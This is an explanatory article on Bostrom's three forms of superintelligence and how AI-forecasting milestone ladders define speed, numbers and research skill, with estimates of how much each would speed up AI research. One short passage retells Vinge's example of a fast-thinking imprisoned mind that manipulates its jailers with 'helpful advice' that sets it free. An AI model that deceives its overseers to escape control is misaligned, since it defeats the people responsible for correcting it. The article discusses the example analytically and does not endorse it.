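# Speed, Collective and Quality Superintelligence: What Lies Above the Best Human Researchers

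## What are speed, collective and quality superintelligence?

A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly outperforms the best human minds across many general kinds of mental work. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms. A speed superintelligence thinks faster than people, a collective superintelligence consists of very many minds working together, and a quality superintelligence thinks better. The distinction matters for AI research because in many forecasts AI systems take over that work and improve their successors, and each form of superintelligence would help with a different part of the work.

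Suppose the research problem is how to train a language model (a program that learns to predict and produce text) on a tenth of the data it needs today. An excellent researcher whose mind runs a thousand times faster than normal would get through a year of thinking in under nine hours, but a test run that takes one day on the company's chips would feel to her like nearly three years of waiting. A thousand excellent researchers at normal speed could pursue a thousand leads at once, provided that the problem can be split into separate leads and someone can tell which of the thousand reports matter. A single researcher who works at normal speed but is better at seeing what to try would run five experiments where the others would run five hundred, because she would rule out most of the bad ideas before testing them.

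### Bostrom's three definitions

Bostrom defined a speed superintelligence as a system that can do everything a human intellect can, "but much faster", meaning several orders of magnitude faster. His simplest example is a whole brain emulation, a computer simulation detailed enough to behave as the original brain does, running on fast hardware. At ten thousand times human speed, it would read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times human speed, it would do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

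To such a mind, the outside world would seem nearly to stand still. Milan (2024), in *On the potential of superfast minds*, quotes Bostrom's example of a friend dropping a teacup. The fast mind watches it sink toward the carpet over several hours, with time to order a replacement, read a couple of papers and take a nap. At ten thousand times normal speed, a one-metre fall, which takes about 0.45 seconds, would seem to last only about an hour and a quarter. Bostrom therefore expected a fast mind to prefer digital work and the company of other fast minds. At a millionfold speedup, even a signal travelling at the speed of light would seem to take about as long to reach the far side of the globe as the flight takes a traveller now, so fast minds that need to confer often would benefit from running in the same building.

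Bostrom's definition refers only to a human intellect, without specifying whose. *Speed superintelligence*, an entry by Pablo on the Effective Altruism Forum, paraphrases it as what "a typical human mind" can do. The difference matters a lot for research, because a typical person running a thousand times faster is still typical in everything but speed. A comparison with the best human researchers has to start from one of them.

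Bostrom defines a collective superintelligence as one that combines many smaller intellects so that their joint performance, across many general domains, "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system". People already have some sense of what firms, work teams and academic communities do well, whereas nobody has met a human-level mind with a different clock speed. Such groups do well on problems that divide into parts which different members can solve in parallel and check separately. For example, engineers can work on separate components of a space shuttle, and separate staffs can run the branches of a hamburger chain.

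Bostrom's example of a collective superintelligence is MegaEarth, a planet with today's communications and a million times today's population. If one person in ten billion is a scientist of the rank of Newton or Einstein, MegaEarth has 700,000 of them alive at the same time. A world population only 50% larger than today's would not qualify as a collective superintelligence.

One commenter under *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's post on Bostrom's chapter, doubted that more researchers produce proportionally more major advances. Europe had fewer than 200 million people in 1700 and still produced Newton, while today's far larger scientific workforce has not produced proportionally more scientists of his stature. By the commenter's own count, significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of a thousand to ten thousand between 1800 and 2000, which the commenter blamed on scientists'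 inability to absorb most of what their community writes. Others replied that earlier scientists had taken the easy discoveries. One of them, who had worked on graphene, said each publishable experiment in that field was much harder than the one before. The exchange settles little, since the commenter had not put the data online and both explanations fit the decline. However, Bostrom defines collective superintelligence by its level of performance, not its number of members, so a MegaEarth whose scientists could not keep up with one another's papers would not qualify.

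Quality superintelligence is the hardest of the three to define precisely. Bostrom described it as a system "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter". Pablo and Leo, in *Quality superintelligence*, set the minimum speed at that of the typical human mind. Bostrom admitted that "smarter" is a murky notion here, because nobody has met a mind above the top of the human range, so he compared people with other animals instead. Elephants and whales probably have more raw computing power in their brains than people do, so a lack of processing power does not explain why they have no science. A lack of social contact does not explain the gap between people and other animals either. Ants live in large, well-ordered societies, and human trainers have worked intensively with chimpanzees and dolphins, yet even a small, isolated band of hunter-gatherers has abilities that none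 of these animals approach. Bostrom therefore attributed the difference to the architecture of the human brain. A quality superintelligence would be at least as far above people as people are above elephants, dolphins or chimpanzees.

His other argument was based on specific deficits. People with congenital amusia cannot recognise a simple tune but are otherwise normal, which suggests that some ordinary human talents depend on specialised circuits rather than general processing power. If so, a differently built mind might have talents that no human has ever had, without needing more computing power than a brain. Both arguments support the view that architecture can make a very large difference, but neither shows how much improvement on the human design is possible.

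By these standards, only one of the three systems in the opening example is a superintelligence. A thousandfold speedup meets the definition because it is several factors of ten. A thousand researchers are only a large laboratory, and a person who picks experiments better than anyone alive may still be close to the human range. In a weaker sense, the three terms also describe directions in which a system can improve. *Superintelligence 5* compares them to baking, where a better baker may work faster, make more cakes, or make better ones. Most of the argument about AI research concerns early improvements in each direction, well short of MegaEarth or the gap between people and elephants.

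### Direct and indirect reach

Bostrom compared the forms by their direct and indirect reach. A system's direct reach covers the problems it can solve itself. Its indirect reach also includes problems it could solve by first building another kind of mind and handing them over.

He held that the three forms have equal indirect reach, because any one of them could in time develop the technology to create the others. Present-day humanity has the same indirect reach if it can eventually build any superintelligence, though each of the three forms would create the others sooner than people will build the first.

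The three forms differ in direct reach, but Bostrom doubted that they can be definitely ranked, since so much depends on how fast or how much smarter a given mind is. Other things being equal, speed superintelligence suits long chains of steps that must be done in order. Collective superintelligence suits problems that split into parts or that call for many perspectives and skills at once. Bostrom ranked quality superintelligence highest, though only "in some vague sense". He asked whether an office building full of hacks could have produced the equal of *In Search of Lost Time*, which one genius wrote alone. He thought quality alone might solve problems whose parts all depend on one another, so that no step can be checked separately, and problems that need concepts too deep for people to find or use.

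*Superintelligence 5* goes further than Bostrom did on speed versus numbers, suggesting that a comparable fast mind can do anything a collective can do, at least as well. The fast mind doesn't need to divide the task, loses less to communication, and finishes any single piece sooner. A person at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet ten times sooner, whereas ten people searching at once find it only a little sooner than one would. A group does bring varied knowledge and approaches, but the post replies that one fast system could try varied approaches in turn. This reply looks like the weak point, because it presumes that a single mind can think in several people's ways, and many research groups exist because no single member can.

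The claim about indirect reach is only about what happens eventually. It assumes that minds of human ability, given enough time or collaborators, can find the design of a better mind. Even if that is true, the claim leaves open how long the search would take. A forecaster who expects quality superintelligence within a year of some earlier milestone needs another source for that estimate.

### Where the distinction came from

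The idea of machines that improve machines is older than the division of superintelligence into three forms. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, I. J. Good (1966, usually cited as 1965), a statistician, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of "any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. His definition compares the machine with a single clever person and leaves open whether it would win by speed, numbers or insight.

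In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vernor Vinge (1993) distinguished speed from other forms of superintelligence. He used the term "weak superhumanity" for a mind that differs from ours only in its greater speed, and he thought it could still be dangerous. In his example, a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than his jailers would, over years of his own time, come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set him free. Vinge guessed that such a mind would burn out within a few weeks of outside time, but three weeks at that speed amount to more than 57,000 years of thought.

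Vinge argued that "strong superhumanity" would take more than extra speed. He imagined speeding up a dog's mind and asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" He added that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind first. But people, unlike dogs, write down what they learn and build on one another's discoveries, so a thousand human years have added up to a great deal that nobody knew at the start. Vinge's example makes it plausible that speed doesn't help below some level of ability, but it doesn't show whether the best human researchers are above the level needed to design better minds.

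Seventeen years later the philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguished the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion" and argued that either could happen without the other. The speed explosion, an argument he traced to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, goes like this. Suppose that designers double the speed of computer processors every two years, and that AI systems of human ability take over the design work. The first doubling takes them two years. They now run twice as fast, so the next takes one year, then six months, then three:

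2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

Within four calendar years, speed would grow beyond any limit, if physics allowed it, without any designer becoming more intelligent. If each generation were also 10% more intelligent than the last, then after ten generations, still within the four years, the machines would be 1,024 times as fast and about 2.6 times as intelligent, on whatever scale gives "10% more intelligent" a meaning. Chalmers assumed throughout that gains in speed alone "do not count as increases in intelligence". The computer scientist Marcus Hutter later examined how speed and intelligence are related. Chalmers mentioned in a footnote that Solomonoff had also discussed what one might call a "population explosion", a fast-growing number of artificial AI researchers. Writers had therefore described runaway growth in each of Bostrom's three forms before his book appeared.

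The argument for an intelligence explosion also assumes what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis: a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. This may not hold. If a 10% gain in intelligence leads to only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, intelligence levels off about 21% above its starting point.

Chalmers also anticipated the idea of indirect reach. He did not think emulation alone leads beyond human intelligence, because emulating a brain more faithfully does not make it smarter. But emulated brains running on faster hardware or in large clusters might create a more intelligent AI much sooner than people could without them.

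The AI researcher Murray Shanahan used a stricter definition in *Satori Before Singularity* (2012), reserving the label "AI+" for a mind that nobody could get simply by making human-level AI faster, larger or more numerous. His candidate for a limit that speed and numbers cannot remove was the human habit of dividing the world into subject and object, which he blamed for the deadlock over consciousness. By his definition, a fast or numerous AI might build a better mind, but no amount of speed or numbers could add up to one. Bostrom, by contrast, thought that a collective whose members became integrated enough could turn into a single mind, and so into a quality superintelligence.

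Bostrom's list doesn't imply that the three forms will arrive in a particular order. They can also be combined. A company that owns a digital mind can run it on faster hardware, run more copies of it, and work on improving it at the same time.

### The vocabulary of AI research

AI companies use their chips both to train models and to run them. Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers inside it, until the model performs well. Running the model, or inference, uses the finished weights. Running it faster or in more instances doesn't change those weights, so anyone who hopes to gain quality from greater speed and more instances has to explain either how thinking for longer or in parallel makes up for fixed weights, or how the results of that thinking are used in training.

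Copies are instances of the same model running at the same time. Each starts with everything the original learned in training, whereas a new human researcher needs decades of upbringing and education. Bostrom added that digital minds might swap memories by exchanging files, and that copies with a common goal would avoid many of the quarrels that slow human organisations.

Serial time is the length of one unbroken line of thought. A thousand copies working for a day produce a thousand days of labour but only one day of serial time, while one copy working for a day at a thousand times the speed produces a thousand days of both. Hardware speed is a poor guide to how much serial time a model gets. *Superintelligence 5*, following Bostrom, puts digital components at ten million times the speed of neurons, but a language model performs an enormous number of operations for every word it writes,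 so it thinks nowhere near ten million times as fast as a person.

Effective compute is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. A company with ten times as many chips as a rival and algorithms three times as efficient has thirty times the effective compute. If its researchers find a method that gets the same result from half the computation, its effective compute doubles without any new chips.

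Research taste is skill at choosing research directions and experiments, and at drawing the right conclusions from the results. The third researcher in the opening example had more of it than the others. In AI research, better judgment per thought shows most directly in research taste, because every experiment takes compute and calendar time however fast its designer thinks.

A software-only intelligence explosion is Good's loop running on a fixed stock of chips. AI systems find better algorithms, which raise effective compute and produce better AI systems. These then find the next improvements sooner. Unlike Solomonoff's speed explosion, this loop doesn't need a new generation of processors at each step. It accelerates if each improvement increases research ability by more than enough to offset the added difficulty of finding the next one. Otherwise, it fizzles out.

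## Which of the three do the published milestone ladders measure?

Forecasters usually divide a software-only intelligence explosion into a list of stages, called a milestone ladder. At one stage an AI can do all of a company's coding, later it can do all of the research, and eventually it is much better at research than any human. Readers can't tell from a name like "superhuman coder" whether the AI would be faster than people, more numerous or better per thought, so they have to check the definition. A post on the blog Planned Obsolescence warned that changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast of someone who expects powerful AI within a few years.

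### Thirty times the speed and thirty times the agents

AI 2027 is a scenario from April 2025 in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, uses its AI systems to build better ones. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, defines four milestones in this process. The lowest is the superhuman coder (SC), which is as good as the company's top coder at the coding that AI research involves. Using 5% of its compute, the company must be able to run 30 SC agents (AIs that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves) for each of its human researchers. Each agent must finish coding tasks, on average, 30 times as fast as the top coder. The SC must also match other top coders with different specialities.

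The superhuman AI researcher (SAR) and the superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) both require thirty times the speed and thirty times the agents, so only the required skill changes above the SC.

The AI's skill becomes broader from SC to SAR. Kokotajlo and Lifland divided AI research into implementing experiments (coding, running and monitoring them) and selecting experiments (thinking them up, ranking them and interpreting the results). An SC matches the best humans at implementation, and a SAR matches them at both. They expected AI to master implementation first, because examples of code are plentiful and it is easier to check whether code works than whether an experiment was worth running. But an SC would already have some research taste, and they gave a 15% chance that the first SC would also be a SAR.

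The AI's skill increases from SAR to SIAR. Kokotajlo and Lifland compared the value of researchers' work on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal ratios. On that scale, the gap between a SAR and an SIAR is twice the gap between the company's median researcher and its best one. If the best researcher's work were worth three times the median researcher's, an SIAR's would be worth nine times the best researcher's, or 27 times the median's. Kokotajlo and Lifland took their own ratio from a small survey of AI company staff. Their comparison covers only skill at the mental work, not how far a shortage of compute would hold the better researcher back.

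The top milestone is artificial superintelligence (ASI), which is better than the best human professional at every cognitive task, by twice the gap between the best professional and the median one. The median now comes from a whole profession rather than one company's staff, which probably makes the gap wider. Kokotajlo and Lifland also described the ASI as "roughly, an SAR but for every cognitive task". That suggests that both factors of 30 still apply, but the definition doesn't repeat them.

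The thirtyfold speed is less like Bostrom's speed superintelligence than it sounds, because it refers to how quickly an agent finishes a task, not how fast it thinks. An agent that took each step only ten times as fast as the top coder would qualify if it needed a third as many steps. Bostrom would count part of that advantage as quality. Kokotajlo and Lifland also left out the time experiments take to run, so an SC that writes a test in two minutes where the top coder needs an hour meets the requirement even if both then wait overnight for the result.

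Counting agents is complicated in a similar way, because one agent may consist of several copies of the model. In the simplest case, the copies all attempt the same task and the agent submits the best attempt. Kokotajlo and Lifland projected that in 2027 OpenBrain would have computing power equal to ten million Nvidia H100 data-centre chips. They estimated that 5% of it could run 200,000 copies of an automated researcher, each producing about 400 tokens (words or parts of words) per second. They treated this workforce as equivalent to 50,000 agents, each working thirty times as fast as the best humans. That is an average of four copies per agent, so the number of agents excludes the extra copies used to make each agent faster or better.

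The definitions therefore specify how much work the agents finish, but not how they do it. Someone who saw only the finished work could not tell how much of it came from faster thinking, extra copies or better judgment. According to a footnote, the thirtyfold number refers to the staff that the company would have had without automation, as Kokotajlo and Lifland projected it in 2025. Otherwise a company could come closer to the milestone by firing researchers.

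Thirty times human speed is about one and a half orders of magnitude, which is modest beside the several that Bostrom wrote of. Fifty thousand agents are a large research organisation, but far smaller than his MegaEarth. Together, the agents would do 1.5 million years of top researchers' work in one calendar year, if the work divided neatly and no agent had to wait for experiments. A SAR needs no better judgment than the best human researchers have. Only the SIAR and the ASI do, and Kokotajlo and Lifland measured the lead of these two over the best humans in gaps between one human and another, which are much smaller than the gap between people and elephants in Bostrom's account of quality.

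### The same names without the thirties

In December 2025, the forecasters replaced this ladder with the one in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a mathematical model of how AI research speeds up as AI takes over more of it. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder (AC), an AI that could replace all the human coders at a present-day AI company, using 5% of the company's compute, with coding going as fast as it would with the human coders and no AI. In an April 2026 update, Kokotajlo (2026) restated the milestone as the point at which a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

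Neither version sets a speed or a number of copies. A company with a thousand coders could replace them with a thousand AIs that work at human pace or with far fewer fast ones. In the model, however, speed is worth more than number. In a footnote, the AI Futures Project equated a tenfold gain in the speed of coding labour with roughly a hundredfold gain in the number of coders.

Although the AC's definition has no speed requirement, the forecasters expect companies to code much faster by the time they have one. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which the same group released in August, tracks "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. Kokotajlo's median estimate is an uplift of about 20 when the AC arrives, and the full model gives 32. These figures describe engineers and AIs working together, whereas the definition compares AIs alone with engineers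 alone. AIs on their own get stuck on the coding tasks they do badly, but engineers with AI can do those tasks themselves and leave the rest to the AI.

The difference is large. Suppose that, at the Automated Coder threshold, AIs without engineers get as much done as engineers without AIs, and that the two together work twenty times as fast as either alone. A company that has just reached the milestone would then lose 95% of its coding speed by dismissing its engineers.

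Planned Obsolescence uses a stricter test, for the full automation of AI research and development. The leading AI company passes if firing all its technical staff would slow its progress on relevant benchmarks by less than 25%. This compares AI alone with AI and people together, so the company passes only if people have become nearly unnecessary. The company in the example would fail because it still depends on its engineers and the AC's definition doesn't cover its researchers. Both tests measure a workforce's total output, and greater speed, numbers or quality can each raise that output.

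The next milestone is again the SAR, but with a different definition. It must qualify as an AC and match the research taste that the company's human researchers would have if each were as skilled as the best one. The AI Futures Project dropped both thirtyfold requirements, so a SAR no longer has to be faster or more numerous than the people it replaces. On paper, the older SAR has to supply 900 times as much labour as the newer one, so their forecast dates are not interchangeable. The same applies to the two coding milestones, since the August update describes the SC as "somewhat stronger" than the AC.

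The only remaining limit on the SAR's speed and numbers is indirect, through its compute budget. It may use 1% of the company's compute for research taste, on top of the 5% for coding. The budget for taste is smaller because companies now spend more human labour on coding than on choosing experiments. A system with superb judgment that needed half the company's chips would not qualify, nor would one so slow that 1% of the chips couldn't supply as much judgment as the whole research staff. Within the budget, the company can freely trade speed against numbers.

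The SIAR has the same budgets and must also qualify as an AC. Its lead over the best researcher is again twice the best researcher's lead over the median, but measured in standard deviations, a measure of spread in a population. The AI Futures Project imagined drawing an unlimited number of researchers by the same process that produced the company's staff, for example from parallel Earths, and converting the AI's rank among them into a distance from the median on a bell curve. If the company's best researcher is three standard deviations above the median, which is about one person in 740, an SIAR is nine above it, or about one in nine billion billion.

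This method defines quality by population size, since an SIAR is as good as the best member of an enormous population of human researchers. It agrees with the older definition if the value of researchers' work follows a lognormal distribution, in which each further standard deviation multiplies the value by the same factor. Kokotajlo and Lifland had assumed this distribution in AI 2027. But nobody can sample researchers from parallel Earths, so no test could show directly that an AI had reached nine standard deviations. Someone would first have to estimate how much better work at that level should be.

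The last two milestones extend beyond AI research. A top-human-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) equals or beats the leading human experts at nearly every kind of mental work, and the August update uses this as its definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI). With the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, a TED-AI could fully automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States. It needn't do them all at the same time, because there may not be enough compute to run that many copies, but it must be able to do any 10% of them on half of the country's AI-relevant compute. The definition therefore sets a requirement on quantity, though it doesn't specify a number of copies, and an AI that equalled the top experts but needed too much compute to run at that scale would not qualify.

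An ASI in this model must be able to do 95% of remote jobs at a level that exceeds the best human's by twice the best human's lead over the median professional. To make professions comparable, the AI Futures Project defined the median professional as the person who would rank in the middle if everyone who has taken the SAT, the American college admission test, trained for the job. Otherwise, the standard would depend on how many people enter a profession and how good they are. The definition of ASI doesn't repeat the clause about doing 10% of the jobs at once, and it sets no speed requirement.

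From the SAR upward, skill therefore distinguishes the milestones in this ladder too. The model's mathematics reflects this, because the AI Futures Project expects further gains in coding to matter less and less once a shortage of compute for experiments holds research back, and progress to depend more on choosing better experiments. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, doesn't separate research taste from software engineering. METR therefore treats its model as a forecast of when AC or SAR arrives, not of the time from SAR to ASI. A model that treats research ability as one skill can't represent an AI that codes no better than before but chooses much better experiments.

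### A bar for whole organisations

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, defines AGI as AI that is roughly as capable as a median human at most cognitive tasks, and ASI as AI that outperforms large groups of human experts in virtually every field. As a rough guide, an ASI must reliably do better than tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years, and do so in about a tenth of the time or less.

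They allowed the human group only the technology and knowledge of 2010, because human abilities improve with tools and education and a comparison with people in general therefore has no fixed level. With no limit on tools or time, the experts could also build an ASI and have it solve the problem. The authors considered a stricter definition too, under which a system counts as an ASI once adding a large group of people no longer improves its performance. They rejected it partly because people who can amplify their own work with AI might keep contributing until the system was far above the original threshold.

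Genewein and colleagues deliberately took no position on the difference between one mind and many. They allowed that a single ASI may consist of millions of instances, and they set the bar high so they would not have to distinguish individuals from collectives. Their approach drew on a theoretical score that two of them, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, had proposed in 2007. The score is an agent's average performance across all computable tasks, with more weight on the simpler ones. Because it treats intelligence as a continuum, the group saw little need for sharp thresholds. The score depends on how well the whole system performs, however many minds it contains.

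As a result, an AI might pass much of DeepMind's test without being wiser than the best people. Thirty thousand experts do 300,000 years of work in a decade. The 50,000 agents in AI 2027 would do five times as much in a year, with skill equal to that of the best human researchers. If they coordinated well, they might meet the standard for ASI within AI research. The obstacle would be experiments that can't be sped up, because DeepMind's tenfold speed applies to the whole task.

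Yet the test covers virtually all tasks, and extra workers don't help with some of them, such as writing a great novel, which is Bostrom's example. By "collective", Genewein and colleagues meant the best result that people could achieve, whether from a group or from one outstanding individual. The best book that 30,000 writers can offer may be the one that the most gifted of them writes alone, so an ASI would have to write a better book than any of them could. For such work the bar does require quality, or at least enough attempts, and a good enough way of choosing among them, to get the same result.

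The two uses of "ASI" aren't interchangeable. In the AI Futures Model, it means an AI with a large lead in skill over the best individual, while DeepMind uses it for a system that beats an organisation by any combination of means. DeepMind also says that a system at human-expert level across a broad set of tasks would arguably be a form of superintelligence, somewhere between its AGI and ASI. A TED-AI would fall into that intermediate category.

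### Rank, task length and the country of geniuses

*Levels of AGI* (2024), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, uses a simpler scale that ranks AI systems by the share of people they outperform. A "Competent" system is at least at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" one at the 90th and a "Virtuoso" one at the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The scale measures only individual skill and sets no minimum speed or number of copies. It also stops at 100%, so an AI that narrowly beats the best researcher has the same rank as one that is as far above people as people are above chimpanzees. The AI Futures Project's parallel Earths avoid this limit because an imaginary population can be large enough to contain someone better than the best living person.

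Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, combined all three advantages in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. His "country of geniuses in a datacenter" is an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, running as millions of instances, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The instances can work separately or together. This description helps readers imagine the result but not classify partial cases, such as a million fast instances with only a typical researcher's judgment.

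OpenAI's two goals are closer to job descriptions. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached an "automated research intern", a system that works under human direction and can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities, so the definition concerns the length and type of task and excludes much of what research taste involves. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called an automated AI researcher by March 2028 an "internal goal". The term "automated AI researcher" could fit either version of the SAR, or a system well below both.

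METR's time horizon also measures task length. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes about half the time. The horizon doesn't change if the model finishes an eight-hour task in ten minutes instead of two days, or if a thousand copies of it work on a thousand separate tasks.

Of the three advantages, the time horizon is closest to quality, since a long task gives a model more chances to lose track of its plan or build on an earlier mistake. But a model can finish long tasks without doing them better than the best human would. Kokotajlo noted in the AI Futures Model that the people who set the times for METR's longer tasks tended to be more skilled than those who did the shorter ones. A rise in the horizon therefore reflects both longer tasks and a comparison with more skilled people.

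It is also unclear which time horizon would count as full automation of coding. In April 2026, Kokotajlo lowered his estimate from three years to one year, at an 80% success rate, because a new Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says it is possible that no finite horizon would be enough, and its forecasters now give most weight to coding uplift. One setting in the AI Futures Model controls whether each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last. METR found that changing this setting could move the date of the AC from 2028 to 2049, and suspected that time horizon was too poorly defined to determine the right value.

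The table lists what each definition requires. "None" means the definition sets no separate minimum, though the AI may still need speed or copies to reach the required level of performance.

| Milestone | Speed | Numbers | Skill or performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC (AI 2027) | Finishes tasks 30 times as fast as the top coder | 30 times as many agents as human researchers, on 5% of compute | Top coder, in the coding for AI research |
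| SAR (AI 2027) | 30 times as fast as the best researcher | Same as SC | Best researcher, in all of AI research |
| SIAR (AI 2027) | Same as SAR | Same as SC | Above the best researcher by twice the median-to-best gap |
| ASI (AI 2027) | Probably the same as SAR | Probably the same as SC | Above the best professional by twice the median-to-best gap, at every cognitive task |
| AC (AI Futures Model) | None | Enough to replace the coding staff, on 5% of compute | Output of the human coders without AI |
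| SAR (AI Futures Model) | None | Enough to replace the research staff, on 1% of compute plus the AC's 5% | Best researcher's taste, plus the AC's coding |
| SIAR (AI Futures Model) | None | Same budgets as SAR | Above the best researcher by twice the median-to-best gap, in standard deviations |
| TED-AI (AI Futures Model) | None | Enough for any 10% of US remote jobs, on half of US AI compute | Top experts, at virtually all cognitive tasks |
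| ASI (AI Futures Model) | None | None | Above the best human by twice the median-to-best gap, at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Full automation of AI R&D | None | None | Progress slows by less than 25% without the technical staff |
| ASI (Google DeepMind) | About 10 times as fast as the human group, or more | None; one ASI may be millions of instances | Better than tens of thousands of coordinated experts working for ten years |
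| "Superhuman" (Levels of AGI) | None | None | Better than every individual human |
| Country of geniuses (Amodei) | 10 to 100 times human speed | Millions of instances | Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields |
| Research intern (OpenAI) | None | None | Well-defined tasks of a few days' human work, under direction |
| 50% time horizon (METR) | None | None | Length of task, in human time, that the AI completes half the time |

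## How much would each of the three speed up AI research?

An AI that finishes research tasks thirty times as fast as people do would not make AI improve thirty times as fast, because much of the work is waiting for experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore estimated an AI R&D progress multiplier for each milestone in AI 2027. The multiplier is how many weeks a company would need without AI to match the software progress it makes in one week with AI, on the same chips. They forecast a multiplier of 25 for the SAR, so a year of ordinary software progress would take about two weeks.

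### The estimate for a superhuman AI researcher

Kokotajlo and Lifland built the estimate up from the company's human staff. They first supposed that every researcher and engineer becomes a digital copy who finishes tasks thirty times as fast. The company has the same chips as before, so each copy has a thirtieth as much compute for every hour of work it experiences. In an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, the median estimate was that they would work at 60% of their usual pace with a tenth of their compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40%, since researchers at the leading companies probably depend more on compute, and extrapolated to 22% for a thirtieth. Thirty times 22% is 6.6, which they rounded to 7.

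That extrapolation is a little pessimistic. If every tenfold cut in compute leaves 40% of the pace, a thirtyfold cut leaves 0.4^1.48, or 26%, because 30 is 10^1.48. The speedup would then be 7.7. The poll adds much more uncertainty. With its unadjusted median of 60%, the same calculation gives a speedup of 14, and the individual answers, which ranged from 20% to 100%, give speedups from 3 to 30.

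Next, they estimated that a workforce thirty times as large would triple the pace (90% interval of 1.5 to 6). They reached this figure by brainstorming what the extra researchers could do when compute is scarce. Some could watch experiments as they run and stop them once the company has learned enough, while others could check each design for errors or work on theory, which needs few chips.

They then raised everyone to the level of the company's best researcher, for a factor of 2.5 (1.25 to 5). This is half, on a logarithmic scale, of the gap that their survey of AI company staff had found between an all-median and an all-best workforce. Finally, they took something off because SARs would mostly be copies of one another and share the same blind spots. They called this factor a wild guess and put it between roughly 0.25 and 0.95, so the middle of the range is about 0.5:

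7 × 3 × 2.5 × 0.5 ≈ 26

The 90% interval for the product runs from 8 to 139. The factors multiply, so their logarithms add up and each factor can be given a share of the total.

| Change | Multiplier | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone works 30 times as fast | 7 | 60% |
| 30 times as many researchers | 3 | 34% |
| Everyone is as good as the best | 2.5 | 28% |
| Less diversity | about 0.5 | −22% |
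| SAR | about 26 | 100% |

Speed contributes most, but a SAR is a poor test of what quality could add. It only has to match the best human, so the factor of 2.5 comes from replacing ordinary staff with the best staff and includes no gain from judgment above the human range. Kokotajlo and Lifland forecast a multiplier of 250 for the SIAR, ten times the SAR's. The SIAR has the same thirtyfold speed and numbers as the SAR, so the whole increase comes from better judgment.

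The share credited to the number of researchers is arguably too large. If the loss of diversity is counted as an effect of running copies, having thirty times as many researchers speeds up progress only about 1.5 times. The order of the steps may matter too. The extra researchers arrived when everyone was already working thirty times as fast and compute was scarce. A company that first added copies at human speed might get more than a factor of 3 from them, and less than a factor of 7 from speeding them up afterwards.

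### Why not 417?

Kokotajlo and Lifland also estimated the SAR's multiplier in two other ways. One started with the superhuman coder (SC), for which they forecast a multiplier of 5. They thought an SC would make coding about a hundred times as fast, but that the company would still have to wait for experiments and decide what to try next. They then assigned a factor to each benefit SARs could add. For example, they assigned 1.5 to 3 for catching design errors and stopping experiments early, and the same range for running smaller experiments. Better research taste got two factors, 2 to 8 for having more researchers think about each choice and 1.5 to 5 for having better researchers. Multiplying everything together gave 417, which they rejected because it "feels too high".

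They didn't say which factor was wrong. One likely problem is that the benefits overlap, since a team that already runs small experiments gains less from stopping them early.

A survey they used for their other estimate shows the same pattern. In March 2024, five current or former employees of leading AI companies considered what would happen if each person at their company had 30 AI copies working 30 times as fast. Their estimates of how much faster AI would progress ranged from 1.5 to 20 times, with a geometric mean of about 5. When the respondents estimated the benefits separately, the factors multiplied to about 14. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled the 5, because about half of AI progress comes from software and the rest from larger training runs. They then multiplied it by 2.5 for quality, and their simulation gave 24.

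They were surprised that this figure came so close to 26, and it persuaded them to settle on 25. But the agreement is weaker than it looks. Before adjustments for quality and diversity, the survey gives a factor of about 10 for speed and numbers together, while their own steps give 21. The totals match because they halved their own figure for lost diversity but didn't halve the survey's. Both totals also include the same factor of 2.5 for quality, so the survey doesn't independently test that factor.

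### Labour, experiments and Amdahl's law

Economists describe this kind of problem with a production function, a formula that turns inputs into output. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used one of this form:

rate of progress = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

A is the quality of the company's algorithms, K is the compute available for research, and L is labour, whether human or AI. F combines compute and labour into a single measure of research effort, and θ is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent φ describes whether earlier discoveries make later ones easier or harder to find. The exponent λ is at most 1, and a value below 1 represents duplicated effort, since people who work at the same time often pursue the same ideas. If λ is 0.5, doubling research effort makes progress only about 1.4 times as fast.

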